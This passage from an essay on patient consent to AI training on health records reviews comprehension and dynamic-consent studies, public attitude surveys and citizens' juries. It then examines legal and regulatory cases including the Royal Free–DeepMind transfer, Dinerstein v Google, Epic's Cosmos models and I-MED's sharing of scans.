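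*Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* tested understanding with a quiz. Readers of the traditional form averaged 13.3 correct answers out of 15 and readers of a simplified one 12.8, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most participants understood the blood draw and the right to withdraw. They more often made mistakes about access to their medical records, whether anyone would notify them when their data were used, and large-scale data sharing. People can therefore score well on average and still understand secondary use poorly. Perhaps the simplified form did not help because the main obstacle was that research databases are unfamiliar to most people, not that the form was too long.

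An interactive explanation could do better, because patients can ask about whatever is unclear. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and classed only three as randomised trials. Patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than those who heard about them from a physician alone. In a trial of counselling before vasectomy, clinicians rated the understanding of AI-assisted patients at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for the others, and the consultations were about three minutes shorter. Testing the patients would have been a stronger measure of their understanding than the clinicians' ratings.

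The review also found that AI-written explanations were usually too hard to read. Even the most readable model in one comparison wrote at a US tenth- or eleventh-grade level, above the recommended eighth. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are long out of date, so their error rates are of little use now. Testing newer models would not fix the other limitation, which is that the studies concern consent to medical procedures. Patients considering knee surgery have a strong reason to pay attention and a surgeon who knows what will happen, but patients whose scans may later go to a developer have neither.

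In a survey described in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, more than 80% of participants reported understanding cancer trials better after reading GPT-4's summaries of the consent forms, although GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the source text. *RESPECT* raises the possibility that a chatbot could help people who defer to authority or want to seem like good participants, because they may ask it questions they would not ask a doctor. However, a hospital that wants the data would still choose what the chatbot emphasises.

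The Personal Genome Project at Harvard, which publishes volunteers' genomes and health data, has much stricter requirements. According to *Dynamic Consent*, applicants must pass an online exam on the risks before they may consent. This comes close to guaranteeing informed consent, but it also makes the participants a highly selected group. A diagnostic model trained only on their records would work poorly for everyone else.

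### Dynamic consent

Dynamic consent replaces the single signature with an online account where people can see how researchers use their data and change their choices over time. Patients could decide about each kind of use as it arises, which would address the complaint that broad consent is too vague, but it is difficult to get them to use the account.

*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) tested such a platform in Australia with people in a study of genetic heart disease. The team offered it to 226 people at recruitment, and 35 (15.5%) registered. Emails to 474 people, including some who had not responded to the first offer, brought in 56 more (11.8%). None of these users came back to change a choice in more than two years. The team emailed 50 people who had asked to hear whenever someone shared their data, and none logged in afterwards. Users knew no more about genomic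 testing than non-users did, but the groups were too small to show whether the platform could improve knowledge.

*Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* reports a far higher figure from another Australian programme, where 75% of participants logged on, but this counts only those who had already agreed to receive the platform.

A much larger study suggests that patients may make no choices about their data because they never see the options, rather than because they don't care. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, followed 18,212 Australians who took a screening test for genetic conditions they might pass on to their children. Everyone could open an optional page and decide who might use their samples and data later. Only 23.5% made any choices there, and the rest gave broad consent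 on a different page. Of the portal users who made no choices, 91.3% had never opened the optional page. A few participants enrolled through different software that took them to the page automatically, and 75 of the 86 who did so without help made choices.

That comparison group was small, and most people were in it because of technical problems. Still, the gap between 23% and 87% is too wide to attribute to a difference in how much people cared. When a hospital hides a choice behind a menu and few patients use it, the low number mostly reflects how hard the choice was to find.

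Some people returned to the page when something prompted them. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people changed 202 answers. After an email warned that the portal was about to close, 43 people made changes. News of a health insurer's data breach in October 2022 prompted just one person to make changes that week.

In *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues warn that consent fatigue may lead people to approve requests without reading them, and that people who are not online may be left behind. Their article presents no new data, but the Australian results fit the first concern. In the screening study, 57.5% of those who made choices wanted a notice every time someone shared their data. The heart patients who received such notices took no visible action. They may have been content with the use or may not have read the email.

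### Universities, governments and companies

Once people hear about a use of their data, their view of it depends heavily on who wants the data. The surveys in the table used different questions, so figures can only be compared within the same row.

| Study | What people answered | Universities | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues (Australia, screening study) | Permission for real future use | 78.2% | 59.2% | 33.7% |
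| Cumyn and colleagues (Quebec) | High or very high trust in researchers | 83.2% | 77.2% | 59.1% in Quebec, 41.8% elsewhere |
| Richter and colleagues (Germany) | Willingness to share, among those who approved of donating data | 96.7% | – | 16.6% |

The Australian figures deserve the most weight because the participants were giving actual permissions. If the 76.5% who gave broad consent instead held similar views, many of them agreed to more than they would have chosen had they opened the optional page. But those who did choose may have been unusually cautious. Among 19 participants from couples who had contacted the study team with questions about data, 26.3% of answers were yes, compared with 65.8% overall. The study can't show whether wary people asked more questions or the replies made them wary.

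The German result comes from a 2019 telephone poll that asked 1,006 people whether they would share their data "anonymously and free of charge" so that researchers could improve diagnosis and treatment. 78.8% agreed to this favourably worded proposal, but only 132 people would have shared the data with industry. Dutch patients answered a differently worded question about commercial development of medicines, tools and apps: 28.8% agreed outright, 8.4% refused and 42.3% said that it depended on the institution or purpose. The contrast with Germany may be due as much to the available answers as to national attitudes, because a yes-or-no question counts everyone with conditions as a supporter or an opponent.

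### Conditions people attach to AI training

Interviews and group discussions bring out those conditions better. For *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) ran eight online focus groups with 41 people in the UK. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer project that needed limited data for a clear purpose. They were less sure about an open-ended research database, and most cautious about sharing a child's data abroad and with a company.

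Participants did not reject companies altogether. "I don't have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit," one said, and others thought that companies had the resources to get the work done. They wanted proof that patients would benefit, the names of those using the data, the use of as little data as possible, and consequences for breaches. They thought anonymisation was necessary but could fail, particularly for rare diseases. They also wanted consent for each study, time to consider it and a way to withdraw. Most trusted clinicians more than researchers or company staff to ask for consent, but many doubted that a clinician could explain the risks of AI.

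Plage, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort, trust and benefit*, examined how people respond when an AI starts using more patient data. In Brisbane, 34 people who had recently used health services placed tokens on a board to rate their trust and the benefit they saw, each from 0 to 7. In one story, a doctor tells Abi, a fictional diabetes patient, that her hospital is training an AI on patients' records with their names removed. Participants mostly gave this fairly high ratings. A year later, Abi finds in the settings of a helpful app that the same AI also uses her daily glucose readings, diet, family history and social background. Participants' comfort then fell, mainly because they trusted the use less, and some felt betrayed.

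Plage and colleagues describe this as a reaction to use beyond what Abi had agreed to. In the printed story, though, the doctor only informs her and doesn't ask her to agree. Participants seem to have treated the information as a promise about the limits of the use. If so, a hospital that publishes a notice and later goes beyond it may lose more trust than the notice gained. The evidence for this is thin, because the second half of the story changed several things at once, including the kinds of data and the benefit to Abi. In another story, a patient learns that AI produced the plan for her urgent treatment and that a company has joined the project. Many participants then rated the benefit higher than before, while their trust remained mixed.

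People also care whether a model learns from their record or draws conclusions about them. *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data* (Davis, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 195 Canadians about software that would read medical records and infer facts such as income or ethnicity. Many wanted to be fully informed and to give consent first, usually by opting in, and several wanted to check and correct the results. One participant feared that a wrong guess would affect their care but was unconcerned about the same software producing only statistics. Objections to an AI tool in the clinic are therefore a poor guide to what people think of using their records to train it.

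*If it wasn't for us, there would be no data* (Bedenik, Geaney and colleagues, 2025) reports on five focus groups of seven people in Ireland, only one of which was made up of patients and members of the public. Members of that group wanted more control over their data, but one doubted that they would want to hear about every use. A participant in the data protection and ethics group said that patients may take part in a trial and then find that the Irish health service doesn't fund the resulting drug. No consent form can solve that problem, because it concerns whether patients share in the benefits of the research.

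### Citizens' juries

Most survey respondents give an opinion they formed a few seconds earlier. In a citizens' jury, a small group spends several days hearing witnesses, questioning them and debating before voting. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* describes two British juries of 17 people each, chosen from 355 eligible applicants to match the national population. After three days, 33 of the 34 jurors supported the use of health records for research. Of the jurors, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, 6 preferred an opt-in and 3 would have made all records available without a consent process.

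Information also tended to increase support in *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* (2025), which questioned 24 jurors before and after their discussions. The number who favoured using personal risk assessments in decisions about cancer care rose from 12 to 17. On the use of data from outside healthcare, 14 jurors became surer but 5 became less sure, so explanation does not remove every objection and can raise new ones.

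A jury's verdict depends on who explains the subject and how the organisers frame the question. In *Commercial use of health data*, a British jury heard about uses planned by Connected Health Cities, a health data programme. The programme's director appeared as a partial witness, while its director of public engagement was listed as an impartial one. In *Sharing administrative health data with private industry*, the Australian organisers asked only about sharing data with makers of medicines and medical devices, not with health insurers or marketing companies. This made the discussion clearer, but a hospital could not cite the verdict to justify selling data to an insurer.

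Even a perfectly run jury would not settle whether a use of patient data is legitimate. Jurors can report what a reasonable person might accept after hearing the arguments, which is far more useful than a quick poll. But they cannot consent for a patient who would have refused, and they have no power over the hospital after the jury ends. Their approval is also conditional. When people accept a use because it is secure and benefits patients, someone still has to check whether a given project meets those conditions, which a survey of attitudes cannot establish.

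The comprehension studies show that a signature on a broad form is poor evidence that a patient understood what would happen to the data, so a hospital that relies on signatures alone has a weak defence. The studies are similarly limited, however, because they do not show that the use wrongs anyone. A patient may misunderstand a well-run project that she would have welcomed, or fully understand an exploitative one but be unable to stop it.

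### People missing from the studies

The people least likely to understand a consent form are also the least likely to take part in research about consent forms. Kuo and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers with internet access, and their participants had a median household income of £50,000 to £69,000. The Canadian team advertised in the most common other languages of each province, but no non-English speakers came forward. Its sample was more diverse in other respects. Of those who gave their ethnicity, 72% were not white, and 38% of all participants had an unmet social need such as trouble paying rent. An academic in one of the Irish groups expected that people with less education, lower health literacy or cognitive difficulties would always be less involved in consent.

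Illness can make patients more aware of the risks of sharing data, but it can also make consent forms harder to understand. About three-quarters of Kuo's participants had a chronic condition, which probably made them more alert than the average person to discrimination by insurers and employers. People with dementia seldom get a say in how researchers design consent. *Informed consent in dementia research* (Diaz, Birck and colleagues, 2025) reports a meeting of 29 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their supporters, who discussed the forms of two European projects, one of them on data sharing. The group found the forms too long and too legalistic, and the passages on data protection and AI hard to follow. One supporter admitted that they would have skimmed the form and signed. Participants cared as much about having time to consult relatives as about the wording. One participant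 said, "Either you sign or you are out of the study," and added that people sometimes sign out of desperation.

Children's records may stay in use the longest, and their parents usually decide for them. *Children and young people broadly support health data research* (NIHR Oxford Health Biomedical Research Centre, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge review of studies that asked over 4,700 young people and nearly 1,500 parents or other carers about research on large health data sets. The review found broad support for research with a clear benefit, along with a wish for safeguards and more say in how researchers use the data. Some of Kuo's participants suggested letting children opt out once they grow up, but acknowledged that this would take considerable resources and might be impractical. Opting out as an adult would also be too late to keep the records out of a model trained years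 earlier.

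## The Royal Free and DeepMind: a data transfer and a company-appointed review panel

Britain's best-known dispute over patient data and an AI company began in July 2015, when clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a group of public hospitals, approached DeepMind about developing software. Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company, the year before. In November 2015, DeepMind began receiving the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, who had not been told.

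### The agreement and the app

The trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK at the end of September 2015. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, Powles and Hodson (2017) used this agreement, freedom of information requests and the parties' public statements to reconstruct what happened next. Julia Powles was a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who broke the story.

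The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals since 2010, along with five years of blood tests and many diagnoses. In February 2016 DeepMind announced that it was building an app called Streams for the trust, but did not say how many records it held or what kind. The public learned this from *New Scientist* in April.

Streams alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and causes few symptoms at first. The app used a fixed clinical rule that NHS England had published in 2014, not a trained model. The rule detects a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Streams sent the alert to a clinician's phone with the patient's earlier results. The trust maintains that DeepMind did no AI research on the records.

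The case still shaped the debate on AI because the agreement allowed much more than a kidney app. It let DeepMind build diagnosis and decision tools "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not rule out machine learning. A non-binding memorandum from January 2016 listed possible later projects, such as predicting which patients would deteriorate or die. Powles and Hodson concluded from the memorandum that DeepMind mainly wanted data for machine learning research. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2017) quotes an application in which DeepMind asked the Health Research Authority for ethical approval to study an anonymised version of the records and said that the trust had already agreed. The records collected for Streams could therefore have been used to train machine learning models.

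### Was it direct care?

British clinicians may share a patient's identifiable records without asking the patient when the recipient helps to care for them. A surgeon who briefs a nurse relies on implied consent, because the patient would expect them to share the information. Other uses need explicit consent or special approval. The trust relied on implied consent for all 1.6 million people.

Powles and Hodson found this hard to believe. By the trust's figure, acute kidney injury affected just over one in six inpatients, so most of the people in the data would never need the app. Some had never had the relevant blood test, and others had left the hospital for good or died. If a possible future kidney injury were enough to justify holding someone's records, DeepMind could hold the records of everyone in the NHS. Powles and Hodson suggested that Streams should fetch a patient's history only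 after a blood test.

DeepMind wrote to the journal alleging 37 errors in the article, and the editor reprinted the letter in full (Kun (2018), in *Editorial DeepMind*). DeepMind's main reply was that hospitals cannot predict which patients will return. A healthy 25-year-old with appendicitis can develop kidney injury, and the doctor then needs the patient's history at once. Family doctors likewise keep all their patients' records, including those of healthy people, on a software company's system. DeepMind considered fetching records on demand unsafe. It also said that its engineers had built the app with simulated data. Several of the 37 points disputed judgements rather than facts, such as whether the trust's privacy assessment was adequate. The journal stood by its decision to publish the article.

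DeepMind's comparison with family doctors works well for an app that clinicians use on the ward, but in late 2015 and 2016 the trust was still testing Streams. Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement* defends using real data on the grounds that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested system. That justifies testing on some real records, but it does not explain why the test needed 1.6 million records.

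### The Information Commissioner's finding

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reached much the same view on 3 July 2017, ruling that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law in force before the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free*, the ICO found that the trust had not shown that using so many records for a safety test was necessary and proportionate. Patients could not object because they did not know enough about the test. The written agreement was deficient, and the trust had not assessed the privacy risks before the project started.

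The ICO did not fine the trust. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, it is doubtful that the ICO could have, because a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The trust instead signed an undertaking that included establishing a proper legal basis for future work, and it kept using Streams.

The ICO made no finding against DeepMind, which it treated as a data processor. Under the 1998 Act, only controllers were directly liable. Powles and Hodson had written that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, since the agreement left it wide discretion. DeepMind answered that it chose only technical means, such as how to store the data, and that the trust decided what the data was used for. In its response to the ruling, DeepMind (2017) admitted that it hadn't done enough to make patients aware of its work or let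 them challenge it.

The argument over confidentiality continued in 2018, when the law firm Linklaters completed the audit required by the undertaking and concluded that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful. It reasoned in part that the duty of confidence depends on the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian (2018), an official adviser on health data, had no power to rule on the point but examined it against case law, professional guidance and what patients expect. The choice of test matters because a doctor may see nothing wrong with a transfer that would astonish the patient.

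### The Independent Reviewers

When DeepMind announced Streams, before the press criticism began, it also set up a panel of nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise its health work. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge of that work, chose them personally. According to the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the reviewers were unpaid and elected their own chair, the former MP Julian Huppert. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, and covered the excess when they spent £59,315.

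DeepMind gave its reviewers more access than most companies give outsiders. They signed no secrecy agreement, could speak to the press whenever they wished, saw the contracts without redactions, and hired whichever experts they wanted. The security testers they commissioned found 11 weaknesses, none rated worse than medium. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies handling sensitive data to do the same.

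The panel had access to more than it was asked to review. Mills & Reeve, a law firm the panel had hired, advised that DeepMind was only a data processor and found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence. The panel concluded that any breach during testing was a matter for the Royal Free, which it had no role in reviewing. It therefore had little to say about the most serious complaint, that the trust should never have sent so many records.

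The panel had some influence on other matters. It recommended that DeepMind publish all future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind later published its contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil. The panel also criticised DeepMind for failing to explain to the public its relationship with Google, and repeated the criticism a year later because little had changed.

Powles and Hodson had predicted that hand-picked reviewers were unlikely to disagree fundamentally with the company and might crowd out more sceptical critics. The published reports were more critical than they predicted, but the rules on appointments justified some of their concern. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reports that reviewers would now receive £6,157 a year, and that DeepMind's Head of Applied AI, a post Suleyman held, would make the final decision on new members. The reviewers also agreed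 to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which gave the company time to respond but no veto.

The reviewers had no veto over projects either. DeepMind Health (2017) described them as free to ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. They could embarrass DeepMind, which mattered because the company needed hospitals' trust, but it could ignore them or dissolve the panel.

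In June 2018 the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to break a promise that went beyond its legal obligations. It recommended finding a way to keep such promises in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The Verge's *Google deepmind health app privacy concerns uk nhs medical data* (2018) quotes a spokesperson saying that the panel "was a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort.

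The hospitals were in a stronger position than the reviewers, who had only a pledge from a company that no longer wanted them. The hospitals' contracts did not move to Google automatically, and break clauses allowed them to leave. The Royal Free chose to stay and signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019.

### Prismall v Google

One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google UK and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people, seeking damages for loss of control over their records. He sued for misuse of private information because a data protection claim looked hopeless after *Lloyd v Google* (2021), in which the UK Supreme Court ruled out group damages for data protection breaches without proof of what each person had suffered.

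Prismall used a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone who has the "same interest" in the claim. The others do not have to sign up, which makes it practical to sue on behalf of over a million people, but the court cannot examine each person's circumstances. The whole claim fails if it would fail for the member of the group with the weakest case, whom UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls the "lowest common denominator" claimant.

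To win, a claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which depends on what the record contained and what the patient had already made public. Some records might reveal a serious illness and others little more than a brief visit, and some patients might have described their treatment on social media. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023 because the weakest cases had no realistic prospect of success, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024.

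Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, says that if claimants leave out individual circumstances so that everyone has the same interest, they may have too little left to win the case, but if they include them, the group no longer has the same interest. According to BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions*, the court said that such claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring". 5 Essex Chambers, in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), thinks the ruling probably ends representative claims in information law.

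Neither court decided that the transfer had been lawful. A patient with a sensitive record could still sue alone, but few would risk the legal costs for modest damages. Perversely, the rule also makes it harder for patients to sue together when a hospital shares records more indiscriminately, because the group will contain more trivial cases. A smaller group, such as people whose records revealed the same stigmatised illness, might do better, although defendants could still point to differences in what each had disclosed. Unless Parliament creates another kind of group claim, most patients will have to rely on the regulator, which cannot award them compensation.

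### What a lawful transfer would have left unsolved

The answers to the five questions improved after the press exposed the deal, though unevenly.

| Question | At the transfer in November 2015 | By mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Can patients see the use? | No | Largely: DeepMind had published its contracts with few redactions |
| Can they refuse it with effect? | No, because nobody had told them | They could opt out, but the trust had publicised this only in May 2016 |
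| Do they share in the decision? | No: the trust's executive board approved the agreements | They could advise: DeepMind had a user group of over 50 patients and carers |
| Can an independent body stop it? | Regulators had powers, but nobody consulted them before the transfer | The ICO could, but let Streams continue; the reviewers could not |
| Do the gains return to them? | Only as a hope of faster treatment | Nurses reported saving time, but the independent evaluation was unfinished |

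The first two failures were closely tied to the breach of law, and the trust could have avoided them. It could have told its patients even if, as DeepMind argued, no hospital could practically obtain consent for software on this scale. Powles and Hodson point to a 2015 project around Bristol in which everyone in the area received a letter about a shared record system and could opt out.

If the Royal Free had done the same, tested Streams on a justifiable number of records and signed a tighter contract from the start, the ICO's main complaints and much of the ethical objection would not have arisen. Hospitals routinely buy software without asking patients to approve the supplier, and the contract that replaced the original agreement in November 2016 made Streams look much more like an ordinary purchase.

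The wider deal would still have been open to criticism. In the January 2016 memorandum, the trust hoped for "reputational gain" from its partner, while DeepMind stood to gain a place to test products, advice on what to build and data for research. The public had no part in deciding whether this exchange was fair. David Myers, one of the trust's patient governors, publicly supported Streams, but supporting a finished app is different from negotiating the terms of the deal.

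DeepMind's work with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London raised the same problem, though it was not illegal. This project did train AI on one million anonymised eye scans, but DeepMind had research approval and announced its purpose. Powles and Hodson still objected that DeepMind would keep the resulting algorithms, so the NHS might have to pay for a product developed from its own patients' data. They proposed giving the NHS a stake in such products, or free or discounted use.

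DeepMind replied in the panel's 2018 report that much of the value comes from its expertise and from the work of preparing the data. That is a fair argument for a share of the gains, but it does not settle how large the share should be. Moorfields benefited by keeping control of the cleaned-up data set, which other researchers soon used for eight conference posters. But the hospital and the company had agreed the terms between themselves and had not published them as of October 2016. Data protection law gave the ICO no power to decide whether those terms were a fair exchange for the data.

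## De-identified records used without consent in the United States and Australia

The Royal Free broke the law, so three other projects are better tests of whether a lawful use of records can wrong patients. In Chicago, a university hospital gave Google more than six years of patient records, and a patient's lawsuit over the transfer failed. Epic Systems, which makes record software for American hospitals, trained models on the records of 118 million patients. In Australia, the radiology chain I-MED passed millions of scans to an AI company, and the privacy regulator took no action. All three projects relied on removing identifiers from the records instead of asking each patient about the training.

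### Two routes to de-identification under HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out two ways a hospital can take its records outside the rule.

The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers. The list includes every part of a date except the year, so the record can keep only the year of an admission, discharge, birth or death.

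Alternatively, the hospital can hire an expert in statistical methods. The expert must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, using the records alone or with other reasonably available information. The rule does not define "very small" with a number, but the expert must document the analysis. Records de-identified this way can still include dates.

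Holland & Knight's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and How to Comply with HIPAA* (2023) explains that HIPAA no longer applies to records once they are de-identified. HIPAA therefore does not stop a hospital from selling them, or the buyer from training a model on them or reselling them, without telling patients. Only a contract or another law can limit these uses.

HIPAA also recognises an intermediate category, the limited data set. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers but may keep exact dates, towns and postcodes. HIPAA still protects these records. The hospital may share them without patients' permission for research, public health or its own operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. But if the hospital receives more in return than it costs to prepare and send the data, the transfer counts as a sale, and patients must authorise it in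 writing.

### How dates and rare events single out a patient

Suppose a hospital admits 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year, and shares their records with the names removed. Someone with access to the records wants to find a neighbour, a woman in her forties who went into hospital on 4 March and came home on 9 March. Women in their forties account for 8% of admissions, and one stay in eight lasts five nights.

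- If the file contains exact dates, 8 women in their forties were admitted on 4 March, and only one of them is likely to have left on 9 March.
- If it contains only the year, 2,920 records fit. Even if the file also gives the length of each stay, 365 remain.
- If the neighbour had a heart transplant, and the hospital performed only one that year on a woman in her forties, the year is enough to find her.

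The searcher can then read the rest of her record, including diagnoses she has told nobody about.

Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount hides when she was in hospital but preserves the gaps between her visits. Someone who knows that she returned after 74 days, and again 12 days later, may find only one record with those gaps. If she had a heart transplant, grouping transplants with other heart operations would make her harder to identify, but a model trained on the records would then learn less about transplants.

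### Dinerstein v. Google

In December 2016, the University of Chicago agreed to give Google the records of every adult treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. Google wanted to train models to predict events such as readmission. The records contained diagnoses, medications, test results, vital signs, dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. The partners described the records as de-identified but called them a limited data set in their agreement. The University of California, San Francisco, contributed to the same study but did not supply dates of service or notes.

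Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. He argued that Google could identify him by matching the dates in the records with his phone's location history. His complaint cited a study by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney, who had re-identified 43% of patients in Washington State records. Like the searcher in the example, Sweeney was trying to match known patients, so the figure does not measure the risk for a record picked at random. Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified anyone. The agreement prohibited Google from trying, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023).

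Dinerstein had also signed an admission form that allowed the hospital to share his information for research its review board had approved as minimal risk. Under the form, he would not be paid if the research proved valuable. He had therefore agreed to research in general terms, although nobody asked him about Google. However, the hospital promised in its privacy notice to get written permission before selling a patient's medical information.

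Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case in September 2020 but accepted some of Dinerstein's arguments. In return for the records, the university had received a perpetual licence to use Google's trained models for its own non-commercial research. Pallmeyer held that non-monetary compensation could make the exchange a sale, and that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged a breach of the hospital's promises.

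His contract claim failed because he could not show that the breach had cost him money. He argued that he had overpaid for care that was supposed to include privacy, but he could not say by how much. He also asked for a royalty, but a royalty normally compensates the owner of property, and Pallmeyer found that he had no property right in his health information. His privacy claim depended on breach of medical confidentiality, a legal wrong that some other states recognise but Illinois courts had not, and Pallmeyer declined to recognise it on their behalf.

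The appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 on the broader ground that Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury to bring a case in federal court. Pallmeyer had thought that he had standing for his contract and privacy claims. According to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), the appeals court treated re-identification as a hypothetical future risk and held that a broken contract without actual damages was not enough. The court wrote that Dinerstein was challenging "an event that caused him no harm."

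Neither court decided whether the university had illegally sold the records. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, so enforcement falls to the federal health department and state attorneys general. After this ruling, a patient who wants to challenge a similar transfer in the same federal courts will probably need evidence that someone identified her or that she lost money. She is unlikely to have it, because a company that identified her would have no reason to tell her.

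The sale rule would not have applied to the same exchange if the university had removed the dates and cleaned the notes thoroughly enough to meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification. Patients would have been harder to identify, but they would also have lost their right under HIPAA to refuse a sale.

### The Epic Cosmos models

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger project. Hospitals that use Epic's software can contribute de-identified records to a shared database called Cosmos. By August 2025, Cosmos held records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics). Researchers at Epic, Microsoft and Yale used the records of 118 million of these patients to train a family of models called Comet.

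Comet treats a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and learns to predict the next one. To estimate someone's risk of a stroke, it simulates many possible futures for that person and counts how many include a stroke. The researchers tested it on 78 tasks, and it generally matched or beat models built for a single task. It did worse than those models at predicting the complications of high cholesterol, although its predictions were still good. If one patient developed chronic heart failure within a year of a change in treatment and another did not, the largest Comet model estimated a higher risk for the first about 93% of the time.

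In return for their records, health systems that contribute to Cosmos get exclusive use of its data and the tools built from it. Clinicians reach those tools through Epic's software, so Epic controls how the tools reach hospitals, while a council elected by the participating health systems governs the database. The council gives hospitals a say that the Chicago patients never had, but it answers to health systems, whose interests can differ from those of their patients. For example, a hospital may value better predictions of how long patients will stay, while a patient may worry about being sent home early.

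HIPAA does not require hospitals to tell patients about any of this. Some hospitals may mention such uses in their privacy notices, but a patient who read a general sentence about research would not learn from it that her record had been used to train Comet.

Cosmos also merges each patient's records from different health systems into one history. This makes the data more useful, because it can show that a patient treated for diabetes in one city had a heart attack in another. It also makes each history more distinctive and so easier to trace to a patient, just as a second and third hospital visit helped to identify the neighbour. Comet poses a further risk because it generates medical histories, so hospitals need to know whether it can reproduce real ones it has memorised.

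Some useful models need fewer patients. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on 127,332 intensive care patients from a single health system, and it matched the best of 144 conventional models when tested on new patients. However, intensive care produces unusually dense records, and Comet's predictions kept improving as its researchers added data and made the model larger. A project could more easily justify pooling records for rare diseases or long-term predictions than for tasks one hospital could manage with its own data.

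### I-MED and Harrison.ai

I-MED, Australia's largest radiology network, has 250 clinics and carries out more than six million procedures a year. In 2019 it formed a joint venture with Harrison.ai, a Sydney start-up, called Annalise.ai, to build software that reads scans. I-MED's press release about the venture mentioned training on "millions of labelled anonymised imaging data", but few patients are likely to have read it.

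The news site Crikey drew public attention to I-MED on 19 September 2024 by reporting that it had shared scans without patients' consent. Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI* put the number at hundreds of thousands, but the true scale may have been much larger. OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published by the national privacy regulator in July 2025, states that between April 2020 and January 2022 I-MED shared "less than 30 million" imaging studies, each of which can contain several images, and a similar number of reports. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

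Australia's Privacy Act restricts the use of health information for new purposes, but only if it concerns someone who is "reasonably identifiable". I-MED argued that its data no longer did. Before sharing the scans, it had:

- replaced names, addresses and patient numbers with coded values
- moved dates at random within a set number of years
- grouped unusual values into broad categories
- covered text in and around the images

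I-MED's contract also barred Annalise.ai from identifying patients or passing the data on. These measures deal with much of the problem in the worked example, because grouping unusual values helps to hide a rare patient and the contract limits who can search for one.

Annalise.ai found that it had received personal information in a very small number of cases. It reported these cases to I-MED, and the companies then deleted or de-identified the material. The regulator's staff checked samples and found nothing that identified a patient. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind accepted that some risk of re-identification remained but judged it low enough that the data were no longer personal information. The rules on notice and consent therefore did not apply, and Kind closed the inquiries.

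The regulator, the OAIC, acknowledged the limits of its inquiries in its *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise*. It had not opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents, and it did not endorse I-MED's practices. It nevertheless presented the case as an example of good privacy practice. I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* welcomed the findings and described the project as a way to improve diagnosis. *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, by the consumer group CHOICE, instead presented the case as one in which the regulator let businesses "surreptitiously harvest our data to their own ends."

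### Was it enough to protect patients' identities?

Defenders of these projects can point out that nobody has shown a patient was identified and harmed. They can also compare de-identified records to statistics. Hospitals publish infection counts without asking each patient, and few people think this wrongs anyone. If a record can no longer be traced to a patient, it is hard to say what she loses when a model is trained on it.

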